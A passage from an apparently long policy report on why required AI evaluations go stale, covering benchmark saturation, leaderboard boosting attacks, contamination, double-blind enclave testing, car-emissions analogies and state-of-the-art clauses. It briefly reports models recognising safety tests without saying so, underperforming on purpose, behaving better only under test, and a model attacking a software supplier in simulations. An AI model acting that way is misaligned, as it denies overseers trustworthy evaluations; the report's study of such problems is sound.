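| SWE-bench Verified | 18 | 42 of 60 | 6 of 24 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 14 | 46 of 60 | 10 of 24 |
| METR's time-horizon tasks | 14 | 46 of 60 | 10 of 24 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 8 | 52 of 60 | 16 of 24 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | 3 | 57 of 60 | 21 of 24 |

Drafting delays make the problem much worse. If officials choose a new test that stays informative for 14 months and then take three years to bring the rule into force, the test will already have been uninformative for 22 months when the rule first applies. It will remain uninformative for the whole review cycle, whether that lasts two years or five. More frequent reviews would not help, because each replacement would be equally out of date. Three years is realistic, since the first AI Act standard took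 slightly longer from request to adoption.

More generally, if a test is informative for *L* months, drafting takes *D* months and reviews come every *R* months, the uninformative share of each cycle is

1 − (*L* − *D*)/*R*,

as long as *D* is no greater than *L* and *R* is at least *L* − *D*. With a 14-month test and six months of drafting, the share is 87% for a five-year cycle and 67% for a two-year cycle. To get it down to 20%, officials would have to review the rule every ten months. That is hard to imagine for a law but quite possible for a list that a technical body maintains. The 12-month reassessments that the EU's Code of Practice asks of its signatories come much closer to the necessary pace than the two-year review of the Code itself.

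The arithmetic probably overstates the problem in one respect, because these are among the most prominent tests in the field, which developers watch closely and often advertise. A test that developers don't advertise might last longer. The calculation also depends on a better test being available at each review. Epoch did have one ready, having announced FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026, just before Astra saturated Tier 4. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August, with software to verify any proof. Astra scored 3% on this test.

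Tests that have lost their value are becoming harder to replace. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarizes a May 2026 argument by Epoch's Greg Burnham that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one convenient feature, such as short tasks, easy grading or questions that human experts can still answer better than AI. FrontierMath Erdős gives up the last of these and has a budget of $300 a problem, so one run of the whole set can cost about $20,000. A regulator may therefore keep using an old test after it stops being useful, partly because the new one costs so much more.

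### What evaluators can still learn from a saturated test

Most of the tests that have hit a ceiling measure capability rather than safety, and solving every problem in Tier 4 does not in itself make a model dangerous. The 14-month figure is therefore not an estimate of how long safety tests in general last. Tests of whether a model *will* misbehave have a much shorter record, and the UK AI Security Institute describes them as nascent and scientifically harder than capability tests.

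Tests for harmful behaviour can also saturate, with scores near zero. The blackmail test in Anthropic's system card gave a rate near zero for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic estimated that the model very often recognised the test without saying so. This result might mean that the model is safe or that the test no longer provokes the behaviour. Rules can't ignore capability tests either. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to base their risk tiers on what a model can do, so a capability test that has lost its value could affect which safeguards a model gets.

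A saturated test can also still show that a model is over a danger threshold, such as the ability to take over the institute's simulated network. It remains useful for smaller and cheaper models that haven't reached the ceiling, which may be the easiest for criminals to obtain. For rules that depend on a simple threshold, counting 46 months as uninformative greatly understates the test's value.

But the argument works only for positive results that evaluators can trust. A score inflated by leaked answers may exaggerate a danger, which wastes money but probably does little other harm. Tests that reject correct work can keep a dangerous model below a threshold, as can a small budget or a model that performs below its ability. Once every leading model is over the threshold, the regulator needs to know how far over. A model that completes a network attack in three of ten attempts may call for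 different protections from one that succeeds every time against a defended network. A test that records only whether a model can complete an attack doesn't distinguish between them.

There are also good reasons to keep tests unchanged. METR can show that time horizons have lengthened from minutes to many hours only because it measured successive models in the same way. OpenAI's playbook defends this practice, even though a fixed set-up can understate what a particular model can do. If a regulator replaced its test every year and kept no link between the versions, it would have up-to-date scores but couldn't tell whether models were becoming more dangerous.

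When METR changed its tasks and software in January 2026, it retested earlier models so that old and new results shared a scale. A regulator could do the same by requiring both tests for a few months and then dropping the old one. This would add expense, and developers may no longer keep their older models running. But it would let regulators maintain a stable record without making any test permanent, and they could still use the old test's results to show the trend among weaker models after they stopped using it for decisions about the strongest.

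## Trials of hidden, rotating and regulator-run tests

A regulator could try to make a required test last longer by hiding its questions, replacing them often or running the test itself. The wording of the rule could then stay the same for years while the questions changed. These measures mainly protect against leaked answers and developers who tune a model to one test. They don't stop a test from becoming too easy. FrontierMath Tier 4 reached its ceiling in 14 months, although Epoch kept nearly all of the test's problems from the public.

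### How scores reveal hidden answers

A developer learns a little about a hidden test from every score it receives. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set scores about 50%, but some score 51% or 52% by luck. The developer discards the sets that scored below 50% and, for each question, takes the majority answer among the rest. This combined set scores about 57%, though the developer would still score about 50% on new questions.

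*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) calls this a boosting attack. The table shows the approximate score the attack would reach when the true score is 50%.

| Sets of random answers submitted | Score on a 1,000-question test | Score on a 4,000-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57% | 54% |
| 400 | 64% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 61% |

The inflation grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of questions. A test with four times as many questions can therefore take four times as many submissions before its scores are equally inflated.

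The attack works because the final submission depends on earlier scores. If the developer had fixed all its submissions in advance, the chance that any score was wrong by more than ε would be at most

2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*).

With 1,000 questions and a single submission, the score would be within 4.3 percentage points of the true value 95% of the time. With 1,000 submissions, all the scores would be within 7.3 points. The attack gains 21 points from the same number of submissions.

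People can overfit to a held-out test without meaning to cheat. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated artificial data with random labels, so no method could truly predict a label more than half the time. They split the data into a training half and a held-out half of 10,000 examples each, then built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both halves. It scored over 63% on the held-out half. An AI company might get a misleadingly high score in the same way if it tried many versions of its safety training and kept whichever did best on the regulator's test.

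### Limiting what each score gives away

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. Applied to AI, it would give the developer practice questions of the same kind as the hidden ones. When the developer submits a model, a program compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the program returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program stops returning results.

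A developer can therefore submit a great many models if its practice scores are accurate, but it soon loses access if it keeps overfitting. In the random-label experiment, a threshold of 4 points prevented the false result.

The Ladder is simpler. It reports a new score only if the score beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the reported score to a multiple of that margin. With a margin of 2 points, a developer whose first model scores 70% and whose second scores 71.5% sees 70% both times. If a third model scores 72.6%, the developer sees 72%. At this margin, the reported score can rise at most about 50 times, however many models the developer submits.

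Blum and Hardt use this limit in their proof. Since few sequences of feedback are possible, they can apply the ordinary bound to every submission those sequences could lead to. The maximum error then grows with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, which rises very slowly with the number of submissions. But the guarantee is weak for small tests. For 1,000 submissions and 1,000 questions, the formula only guarantees, with 95% probability, that the reported best score is within about 36 points of the truth. With 100,000 questions, the margin falls to about 8 points.

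The Ladder did much better than this in practice. When Blum and Hardt simulated the boosting attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance alone would produce. The method that Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, used at the time produced strongly inflated scores. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams. The competition had little overfitting, and the Ladder ranked the entries almost exactly as Kaggle had. So repeated submissions may do little harm when people are only trying to build a good model, though an AI company that needs a pass to sell its product has more reason to exploit the feedback.

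A company may exploit loopholes in how officials count participants. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed by the Ladder, a leaderboard method, is roughly proportional to the number of accounts one participant holds. If a company submitted through ten subsidiaries, officials would need a test about ten times as large to keep the error the same. They could avoid much of this problem by counting all of a company's submissions together, limiting attempts and reporting only whether the model passed.

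### What happened when researchers wrote new questions

Researchers can check whether an old test still works by writing new questions as similar as possible to the old ones. Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure to collect new images and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking barely changed. Each point of improvement on the old images came with more than a point on the new ones. If developers had mainly been fitting their models to the old test, their later gains should have been smaller on the new images. The more likely explanation for the drop is that the new images were slightly harder.

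Results for language models were more mixed. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems to match GSM8k, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. When people were shown four GSM8k problems and one new one, they identified the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In timed tests, people also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old ones, so greater difficulty can't easily explain a model's lower score on the new problems.

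On these new problems, called GSM1k, accuracy fell by up to 8%. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse than on the old test, whereas leading models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's problems word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation. But even the models whose accuracy fell could solve unfamiliar problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of them.

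Zhang and colleagues think the strongest models had learned to reason well enough that having seen the old problems no longer mattered. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the training data for that model alone. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution, citing a 2026 study by Schaeffer and others which found that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models. Epoch's comparison of the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could and couldn't see supports Zhang and colleagues' view, at least for one model.

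In October 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a well-known ranking of AI models, changed to a version that includes many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. They may have been tuned to the old public tasks, or they may just be worse at ambiguous ones. Separating these explanations would require secret tasks that closely matched the old ones, as in GSM1k.

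### Secret and fresh questions in current benchmarks

The nonprofit ARC Prize, which tests models on abstract puzzles, publishes some puzzles for practice and withholds others. It tests commercial models on a set it calls semi-private, because testers have to send the puzzles to the companies' servers. A separate private set is for competition entries that run without internet access. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), on Gemini 3.5 Flash, takes the model's score on one of these puzzle sets from ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, but Google itself calculated the Gemini scores on another test, Humanity's Last Exam.

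AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is closer to a safety test. It measures how models respond to prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime and self-harm. Developers can work with a practice set, but MLCommons grades models on a separate, hidden set. It also keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed.

LiveBench relies mainly on rotation, with questions based on recent material, such as new mathematics competitions and research papers, and a goal of replacing the whole set about every six months. A model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist when it was trained. But the approach works best in subjects with a steady supply of new material and answers that software can check, so it is less suited to questions about dangerous biology, which can't be drawn from annual competitions.

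Developers can manipulate a test even when its questions constantly change. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask any question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Singh and others, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants of its models there before releasing Llama 4. Companies could choose to publish only their best result. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only through random error, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. The Arena's operators objected that any developer could test before release, and that doing so helps developers find the version people prefer. Even if both points are true, readers can't interpret a published score unless they know how many attempts preceded it. A regulator could require developers to register every attempt before it starts.

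The dispute over FrontierMath concerned who could see the questions. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier results. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known this. Epoch apologised for not being more open and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had done so, but outsiders had to rely on an unwritten promise. A developer can also benefit from seeing questions without training on them, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

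### The double-blind pilot

Evaluators usually test a commercial model by sending prompts to the developer's servers, so they have to trust the developer not to keep the prompts. Alternatively, the developer could hand over the model itself, which is very valuable and could be dangerous if stolen. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way to avoid both risks in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

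The method uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the cloud company running it can't read the contents. A simplified version of the procedure goes like this:

1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software running inside. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it agreed to.
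3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts. Either can hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. Both parties approve the code, and the enclave runs the test.
5. The enclave releases the result to whichever party they agreed should have it, and then shuts down.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate's reserve. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google could not see the prompts or responses. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes PySyft, had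 tried out the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute, but with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public data.

The pilot's protection was incomplete. Removing Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. The parties also relied on a Google service to verify the enclave's signature. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that this required more trust in the company. A suspicious government would probably demand a different verifier.

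The pilot shows that a company and an outside evaluator can both keep their secrets during a real test. It doesn't show that secrecy changed the result, because the paper reports no scores and doesn't compare the model's performance with anything else. The model was also small enough to run on one graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many. The computing overhead is below 5%, and Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacle. A standard contract and pre-approved software might therefore do more to spread the method than faster hardware.

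Keeping the prompts secret during a run doesn't stop a developer from learning from repeated scores. If Google could run a hundred versions of Gemini through the enclave and see every result, it could still adjust the model to the hidden prompts. Officials would also need to limit the number of attempts or use something like the Ladder.

### Regulators and independent testers

Governments have only begun to run AI tests themselves. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a NIST pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. In one of the three scenarios, the application had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, a harmless substitute for protecting sensitive information. NIST combined model testing, red-teaming and trials with ordinary users. Participation was voluntary, so the pilot is weak evidence of how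 companies behave when a licence depends on the result.

Car testing has a longer record. For about two decades, Europe measured emissions on a fixed 20-minute laboratory cycle of mostly gentle driving, and carmakers knew every acceleration in advance. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' real fuel use and found that the gap grew from about 9% in 2001 to 42% in 2016. Over those years the average official figure for new cars fell by 31%, from about 170 to 118 grams per kilometre. After allowing for the gap, emissions on the road fell by only about 10%, from about 185 to 168 grams. Much of the growing gap came from legal choices about how to prepare a car for the test, not from fraud.

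In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable emissions equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although the same kind of car passed in the laboratory. American regulators investigated and refused to certify Volkswagen's next models until the company explained the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted using software that recognised the test. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

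The EU began replacing its laboratory cycle for car emissions in 2017 and added a test on public roads for nitrogen oxides. The road test lasts between 90 minutes and two hours and has no fixed route, so engineers can't tune a car to match it second by second. Before the change, the ICCT found that diesel cars certified to the newest standard emitted about seven times the limit on the road. New models could at first emit no more than 2.1 times the limit in the road test, and roadside measurements later showed that they were much cleaner than earlier diesels. Carmakers had also faced a scandal and better enforcement in the meantime, so the test was not the only cause of the improvement.

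For carbon dioxide, by comparison, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory cycle but set no binding limit on the road. According to ICCT's analysis of German data, the gap between official and real figures fell to about 8% in 2018, then grew to about 14% by 2022. Replacing one fixed test with a better one helped a great deal at first, but the new test's results then began to diverge from real figures too.

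The American small-overlap crash test shows how narrowly manufacturers can respond to a test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, introduced it in 2012. A car travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a barrier with the outer quarter of its front on the driver's side. Two of the first 11 cars earned the top rating, and manufacturers soon began strengthening their designs.

In 2016 the Institute crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned that rating for the passenger side. In the Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed 13 inches further into the passenger's space than it had into the driver's. The Institute started rating the passenger side the next year, and 10 of the first 13 cars it tested got top marks. Manufacturers evidently knew how to protect passengers but had less reason to do so before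 that side was rated. If the Institute had chosen the side at random from the start, manufacturers would have had to strengthen both sides. An AI regulator could likewise publish the whole range of languages, tasks and attack methods it might test, then draw a sample from it for each model.

### What secrecy costs

A developer that fails a hidden test has little basis for an appeal, because it can't read the questions to show that one was faulty. In the double-blind pilot, Google couldn't read its own model's answers either. Faulty questions are common enough for this to matter. OpenAI could expose the faults in SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks and the code that graded them. FrontierMath's problems were mostly secret, and Epoch found the errors in them only about 18 months after launch.

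Regulators could let an independent panel see disputed questions in confidence, as courts do with trade secrets. They could also publish questions after retiring them. Zhang and colleagues committed in advance to releasing GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Publication on a fixed date lets critics find mistakes, but the correction may come after a developer has already lost months of sales. Regulators also couldn't publish questions that would help someone build a weapon.

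Hidden questions can also leak. To test commercial models, Zhang's team had to send every GSM1k problem to them and trust the companies not to train on it. The team withheld a few extra problems from everyone so that it could later check for a leak. An enclave would reduce this risk, but the people who write, store and review the questions can still disclose them.

International tests also raise the problem of who holds the questions. If the American institute kept them for the whole International Network, other members might suspect that American companies had seen them. If all ten members had copies, the questions could leak from any of them. Enclaves might help, because governments wouldn't have to hand their prompts to foreign companies. However, the chips in Google's pilot came from Intel and Nvidia, both American, and governments that don't trust American companies may not trust their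 hardware either.

Each country could instead write its own hidden questions to a shared specification. This would limit the damage from any one leak, but mutual recognition would depend on the national sets being equally hard. The ImageNet study suggests this would be difficult. Recht and colleagues carefully copied the original procedure to make a new test, yet models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it. A model that scored 80% on the old test could have scored as low as 66% on the new one, missing a pass mark of 75% even though the model hadn't changed.

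Rotation causes the same difficulty over time. Suppose two sets of 1,000 questions are equally hard and a model's true score is 80%. Chance alone could make its scores on the two sets differ by about 3.5 points. Officials can reduce the problem by replacing only some of the questions at a time and using the unchanged ones to link successive versions. But the unchanged questions are the most likely to have leaked, so they can't serve as the link indefinitely.

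### Problems that hidden questions leave in place

Secrecy doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. A hidden set of virology questions, for instance, won't show a regulator how much novices gain from the answers. Secrecy may even prolong such a mistake, because outside scientists can't read the questions and spot it. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing what a test is meant to measure, how its questions were written and some typical examples, while keeping the scored items private.

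Hiding the questions also doesn't hide that a test is taking place. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests without any secret information, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. A model in an enclave can likewise recognise a test from prompts it has never seen. Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave would stop a run if a model altered the software around it, but this wouldn't catch a model that only behaves better during tests, because it would leave that software unchanged.

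The EU responded to this weakness in car testing by measuring emissions on the road and requiring national authorities to check vehicles already on sale, with at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations. AI regulators could similarly compare test results with samples of a model's behaviour in ordinary use. They would need developers' records and strong privacy protections for users, and they could still miss a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances. But for common problems such as bad medical advice, regulators could tell from a widening gap between test results and ordinary use that the test was failing, without having to guess what the model had recognised.

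## The legal record of state-of-the-art and best-available-technique clauses

Lawmakers can make it easier to replace a required test that is failing by requiring the best current method instead of naming a test, as Article 55 of the EU's AI Act does. Governments have regulated reactors, factories and power stations this way since the 1970s. The wording of such a clause doesn't go out of date, but somebody has to decide which method is best, and that decision can stand for too long.

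### Three standards in the Kalkar decision

In December 1972 German authorities issued the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a nearby farm sued. The law required every precaution necessary in light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the law and distinguished three standards that lawmakers can choose from.

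| Standard | What officials and courts must establish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | What most practitioners accept | Lags behind new technology |
| State of the art | Which advanced methods work, even if few people use them yet | Harder to establish, since experts may disagree |
| State of science and technology | Which precautions the latest research calls for | May demand something engineers can't yet build |

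Under the lowest standard, officials only have to find out the majority view among practitioners, so practitioners effectively decide. Under "state of the art", officials must judge the technical evidence themselves. Under the highest standard, they must also weigh unsettled science and refuse a licence if a necessary precaution isn't yet feasible. BMUV's *Constitution and Laws* explains that for nuclear plants these officials work for the German states, under federal oversight. In a 1985 case about a planned plant at Wyhl, Germany's highest administrative court held that judges should check how the authorities assessed the science rather than substitute their own assessment.

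Applied to AI, the lowest standard would let a developer run whichever benchmarks most companies report. "State of the art" would require the developer to use a better method of drawing out a model's abilities once a few laboratories had shown that the method worked. The highest standard would prevent the developer from releasing the model if research showed that only an interpretability audit could find a certain hidden goal and nobody could yet do such an audit reliably.

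The constitutional judges accepted that vague wording leaves agencies and courts to decide what the law requires. They thought rigid rules would be worse for both safety and technical progress, and that the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting the precautions.

### Reference documents under the Industrial Emissions Directive

The EU's Industrial Emissions Directive covers about 52,000 large installations, from refineries to pig farms, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)* (2020). Each installation needs a permit based on the "best available techniques". A technique counts as available only if an industry could adopt it at full scale and at a viable cost, which excludes processes that work only in a laboratory.

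A bureau in Seville coordinates a working group for each industry, with members from governments, companies and environmental groups. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 10 February 2012* (2012) sets the group's timetable. Members spend five months agreeing on what to review and another six collecting data. The bureau writes a draft in four to six months, members comment on it, and the group meets again to settle its conclusions. A review should take 24 to 29 months with one draft, or up to 39 with two.

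The resulting reference document describes techniques without prescribing any, but its conclusions include the emission levels that the best techniques achieve. Once the European Commission adopts these conclusions, national authorities must use them as the reference when setting permit conditions.

The Commission aims to update each document within eight years. The table shows how long some industries waited for their first update.

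| Industry | First reference document | Next conclusions | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | December 2001 | March 2012 | 10 years |
| Pulp and paper | December 2001 | September 2014 | 13 years |
| Non-ferrous metals | December 2001 | June 2016 | 14½ years |
| Large combustion plants | July 2006 | August 2017 | 11 years |
| Waste incineration | August 2006 | December 2019 | 13 years |

The eight-year aim dates only from 2010, so the earlier delays didn't breach it. However, the 2012 glass conclusions were not replaced within eight years either.

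Authorities then have four years to update existing permits. *Evaluation of the Industrial Emissions Directive & Targeted Stakeholder Survey* (2019), by the electricity industry association Eurelectric, gives 2021 as the deadline for applying the 2017 conclusions on combustion plants. A power station could therefore have run until 2021 on a permit based on the 2006 document.

Even if everyone keeps to the schedule, a good technique can take 13½ years to become a general requirement. If engineers prove it just after the data deadline in month 11, the conclusions issued in month 29 will omit it unless the group makes an exception for late evidence. The next conclusions follow eight years later, and the last permits change four years after that. Companies can adopt the technique voluntarily before then.

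The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) set tighter rules on timing, according to Pollution Solutions. The exchange of information for a reference document may now take no more than four years, and the forum advising the Commission must give its opinion within six months of the working group's final meeting. The four-year limit is longer than the 39 months in the old timetable, which suggests that reviews had been overrunning. A new centre also gathers evidence on innovative techniques.

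The revision also changes how authorities set limits in permits. They used to choose the more lenient end of the range in the conclusions, but must now set the strictest limits an installation can achieve, according to EcoPolitic's *3 main updates in the EU Directive on industrial pollution*. The European Parliament's *Industrial Emissions Directive* says serious breaches may bring fines of up to 3% of a company's annual EU turnover. Member states had until July 2026 to put the changes into national law, so it is too early to know whether they work.

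### American discharge limits

Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, the Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on what each industry may discharge, based on the "best available technology economically achievable". It must review these limits at least every five years and revise them "if appropriate".

In 2022 the Environmental Integrity Project, an advocacy group, reported that about two-thirds of the limits, which cover 59 industries, had not changed in more than 30 years. The limits for oil refineries dated from 1985. An old limit may still be sound, since a review may find no better technology at a reasonable cost. But in 2008 a federal appeals court held that the EPA could decide whether to consider new technology in its reviews, and in 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency's initial screening of industries didn't adequately consider treatment technology.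 The EPA could therefore carry out a review without learning that a much better method existed.

The EPA updated its 1982 discharge limits for coal and other steam-driven power plants in 2015, after environmental groups sued and obtained a timetable for the update. The agency estimated that these plants by then accounted for about 30% of the toxic pollutants that regulated industries discharged into surface waters.

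The 2015 rule still treated settling ponds as the best available technology for some kinds of wastewater. A federal appeals court struck down those parts of the rule in 2019, partly because the EPA's own evidence showed that ponds did little to remove dissolved metals. If Congress had named ponds in the Act, the judges couldn't have rejected them as outdated. A state-of-the-art clause can therefore help remove an old method, though in this case the removal took 37 years and a lawsuit.

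### Effects on emissions and innovation

By the Commission's own assessment, the Industrial Emissions Directive has substantially reduced air pollution and, to a lesser degree, water pollution. The benefits were much larger than the costs. It's harder to say how much of this came from the best-technique clause, because the directive also sets fixed minimum requirements for some installations, including large combustion plants and waste incinerators.

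The directive did much less about greenhouse gases, as the European Commission (2022) acknowledged. Most of the carbon dioxide from these installations falls under the EU's emissions trading scheme, and their permits can't limit it. A duty to use the best technique helps only with the problems officials apply it to. A state-of-the-art clause for AI could likewise produce excellent tests of what models can do but leave tests of what they tend to do poor.

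The effect on innovation seems to have been positive but small. This is unsurprising, because a technique has to work at industrial scale before it can become a requirement, so the clause mainly spreads existing methods.

Before 1990, American rules on sulphur dioxide required new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed up to 90% of the gas. In a 2003 study, the economist David Popp found that inventions patented in this period made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. After a 1990 law let companies trade emission permits, new inventions began to improve removal as well, because each extra ton removed was worth money. AI developers who only have to meet an accepted standard may similarly look for cheaper ways to run the accepted tests rather than for tests that find more problems.

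### "State of the art" in the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice has levels similar to those in German law. Best practice is the method that providers of the most advanced models accept as best at a given time, and the state of the art goes beyond it. Samwald and colleagues also recognise "more innovative" methods that go further still, but these are optional, whereas German nuclear law requires its highest standard.

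The state-of-the-art requirement covers the methods for modelling and estimating risk as well as the full evaluations before release. Lighter checks during development don't have to meet the same quality requirements. A recital in the Code makes an exception to the general expectation of state-of-the-art measures when a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The commitment on evaluations doesn't repeat this exception, so it's unclear how far a developer could rely on it there.

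The exception makes sense for weak models. If a small model does no better than guessing on basic laboratory questions, even after fine-tuning, a cheap old test may be enough. For a frontier model, the developer would need to trust a negative result, which is hard if the model may recognise the test or perform below its ability. The developer might also need the newer method to show that the older one hadn't missed anything. A regulator that applied the exception loosely would let developers keep outdated tests.

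Under a literal reading of the Code, the "state of the art" must be better than accepted best practice, so a method no longer qualifies once all companies accept it as the best. Enforcing this reading would make ossification almost impossible. But the whole industry can't permanently be ahead of its own accepted practice, so regulators will probably accept any method reasonably close to the forefront.

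Several of the Code's review provisions could reveal that a method is outdated. When signatories reassess their safety frameworks, they must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months. Before release, they must tell the AI Office under what foreseeable conditions their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. They must also keep a record of why they chose a method and supply it on request. If a developer skipped some testing because its model was as safe as an older, safe reference model, and the older model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the missing work.

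### How a list or a habit becomes the rule

Officials can't work out the state of the art again for every permit, so they write it down. Germany's air pollution law requires state-of-the-art precautions, and authorities apply it through detailed technical instructions called TA Luft. The 2002 edition remained in use until 2021. German courts have held that such instructions stop being binding once knowledge has clearly overtaken them, but someone has to bring a case and prove it. A harmonised standard under Article 55 could have the same effect, since it would give developers a presumption of conformity.

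The same thing can happen without an official list. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* argues that the AI Act leaves providers to define what an adequate evaluation is. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. If ten companies run similar benchmarks, the eleventh can most easily defend its choice by pointing to the other ten. An understaffed regulator may accept this, and the clause then requires only what the industry already does.

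A US court dealt with this problem in 1932, in a case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI regulator could take the same position if it knew which better methods were available.

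### Declaring and justifying assumptions

A regulator could also ask developers to show why their tests justify their conclusions. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose this in *Declare and Justify* (2024). Developers would publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, development would have to stop.

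They list three assumptions behind the claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task.
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

The second assumption is stricter than it looks. A test might check whether a model can take over a simulated company network. A model that fails could still get into a real network by attacking a software supplier, as GPT-6 Astra did in simulations, so the test result would show only that the model couldn't use one route.

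Predicting what future models can do requires seven more assumptions. One is that, as developers add computing power, warning signs appear early enough for evaluators to notice them before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify some assumptions about misuse, since evaluators can compare their own efforts with those of likely attackers, but they see no current way to justify several of the assumptions about models that act on their own.

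This approach would address ossification directly, because a test would lose its justification as it became less reliable. If researchers show that models recognise a test, the developer can no longer assume that the test reveals a model's full abilities. The regulator can then reject the test without amending a rule or having a replacement ready.

If nobody can justify the assumptions about autonomous models, applying the proposal strictly would stop frontier development. Barnett and Thiergart accept that consequence for high-risk systems. A government that didn't accept it would have to allow weaker justifications, and developers might then copy the same paragraphs from one report to the next. Reviewers could make copying harder by requiring new evidence for each model. Developers would also have to withhold some details, since a full list of the threats they had considered could give attackers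 ideas.

The Code already contains a milder version of this. Signatories must explain why they consider a model's risks acceptable and record why they chose a method. But they don't have to publish every assumption, and a weak justification for one test doesn't automatically stop development.

### Vagueness, uneven enforcement and large firms

A company may not know what a state-of-the-art clause requires until a regulator objects, and a provider of general-purpose AI can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The German judges thought some uncertainty was tolerable if the alternative was an impractical rule or none at all. A regulator can reduce the uncertainty by publishing its decisions, and could agree not to fine a company that had documented a reasonable choice. The regulator would still need the power to require a better test for the next model.

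Enforcement can also vary from place to place. The Industrial Emissions Directive relies on many authorities across the EU, which have been able to set different limits from the same conclusions. The AI Act avoids much of this by having the Commission supervise general-purpose models itself. The problem would return under an international agreement. If ten countries promised to accept one another's state-of-the-art evaluations, they could disagree about which ones qualified, and might list approved tests to avoid disputes. They could instead agree on a common procedure for challenging a method.

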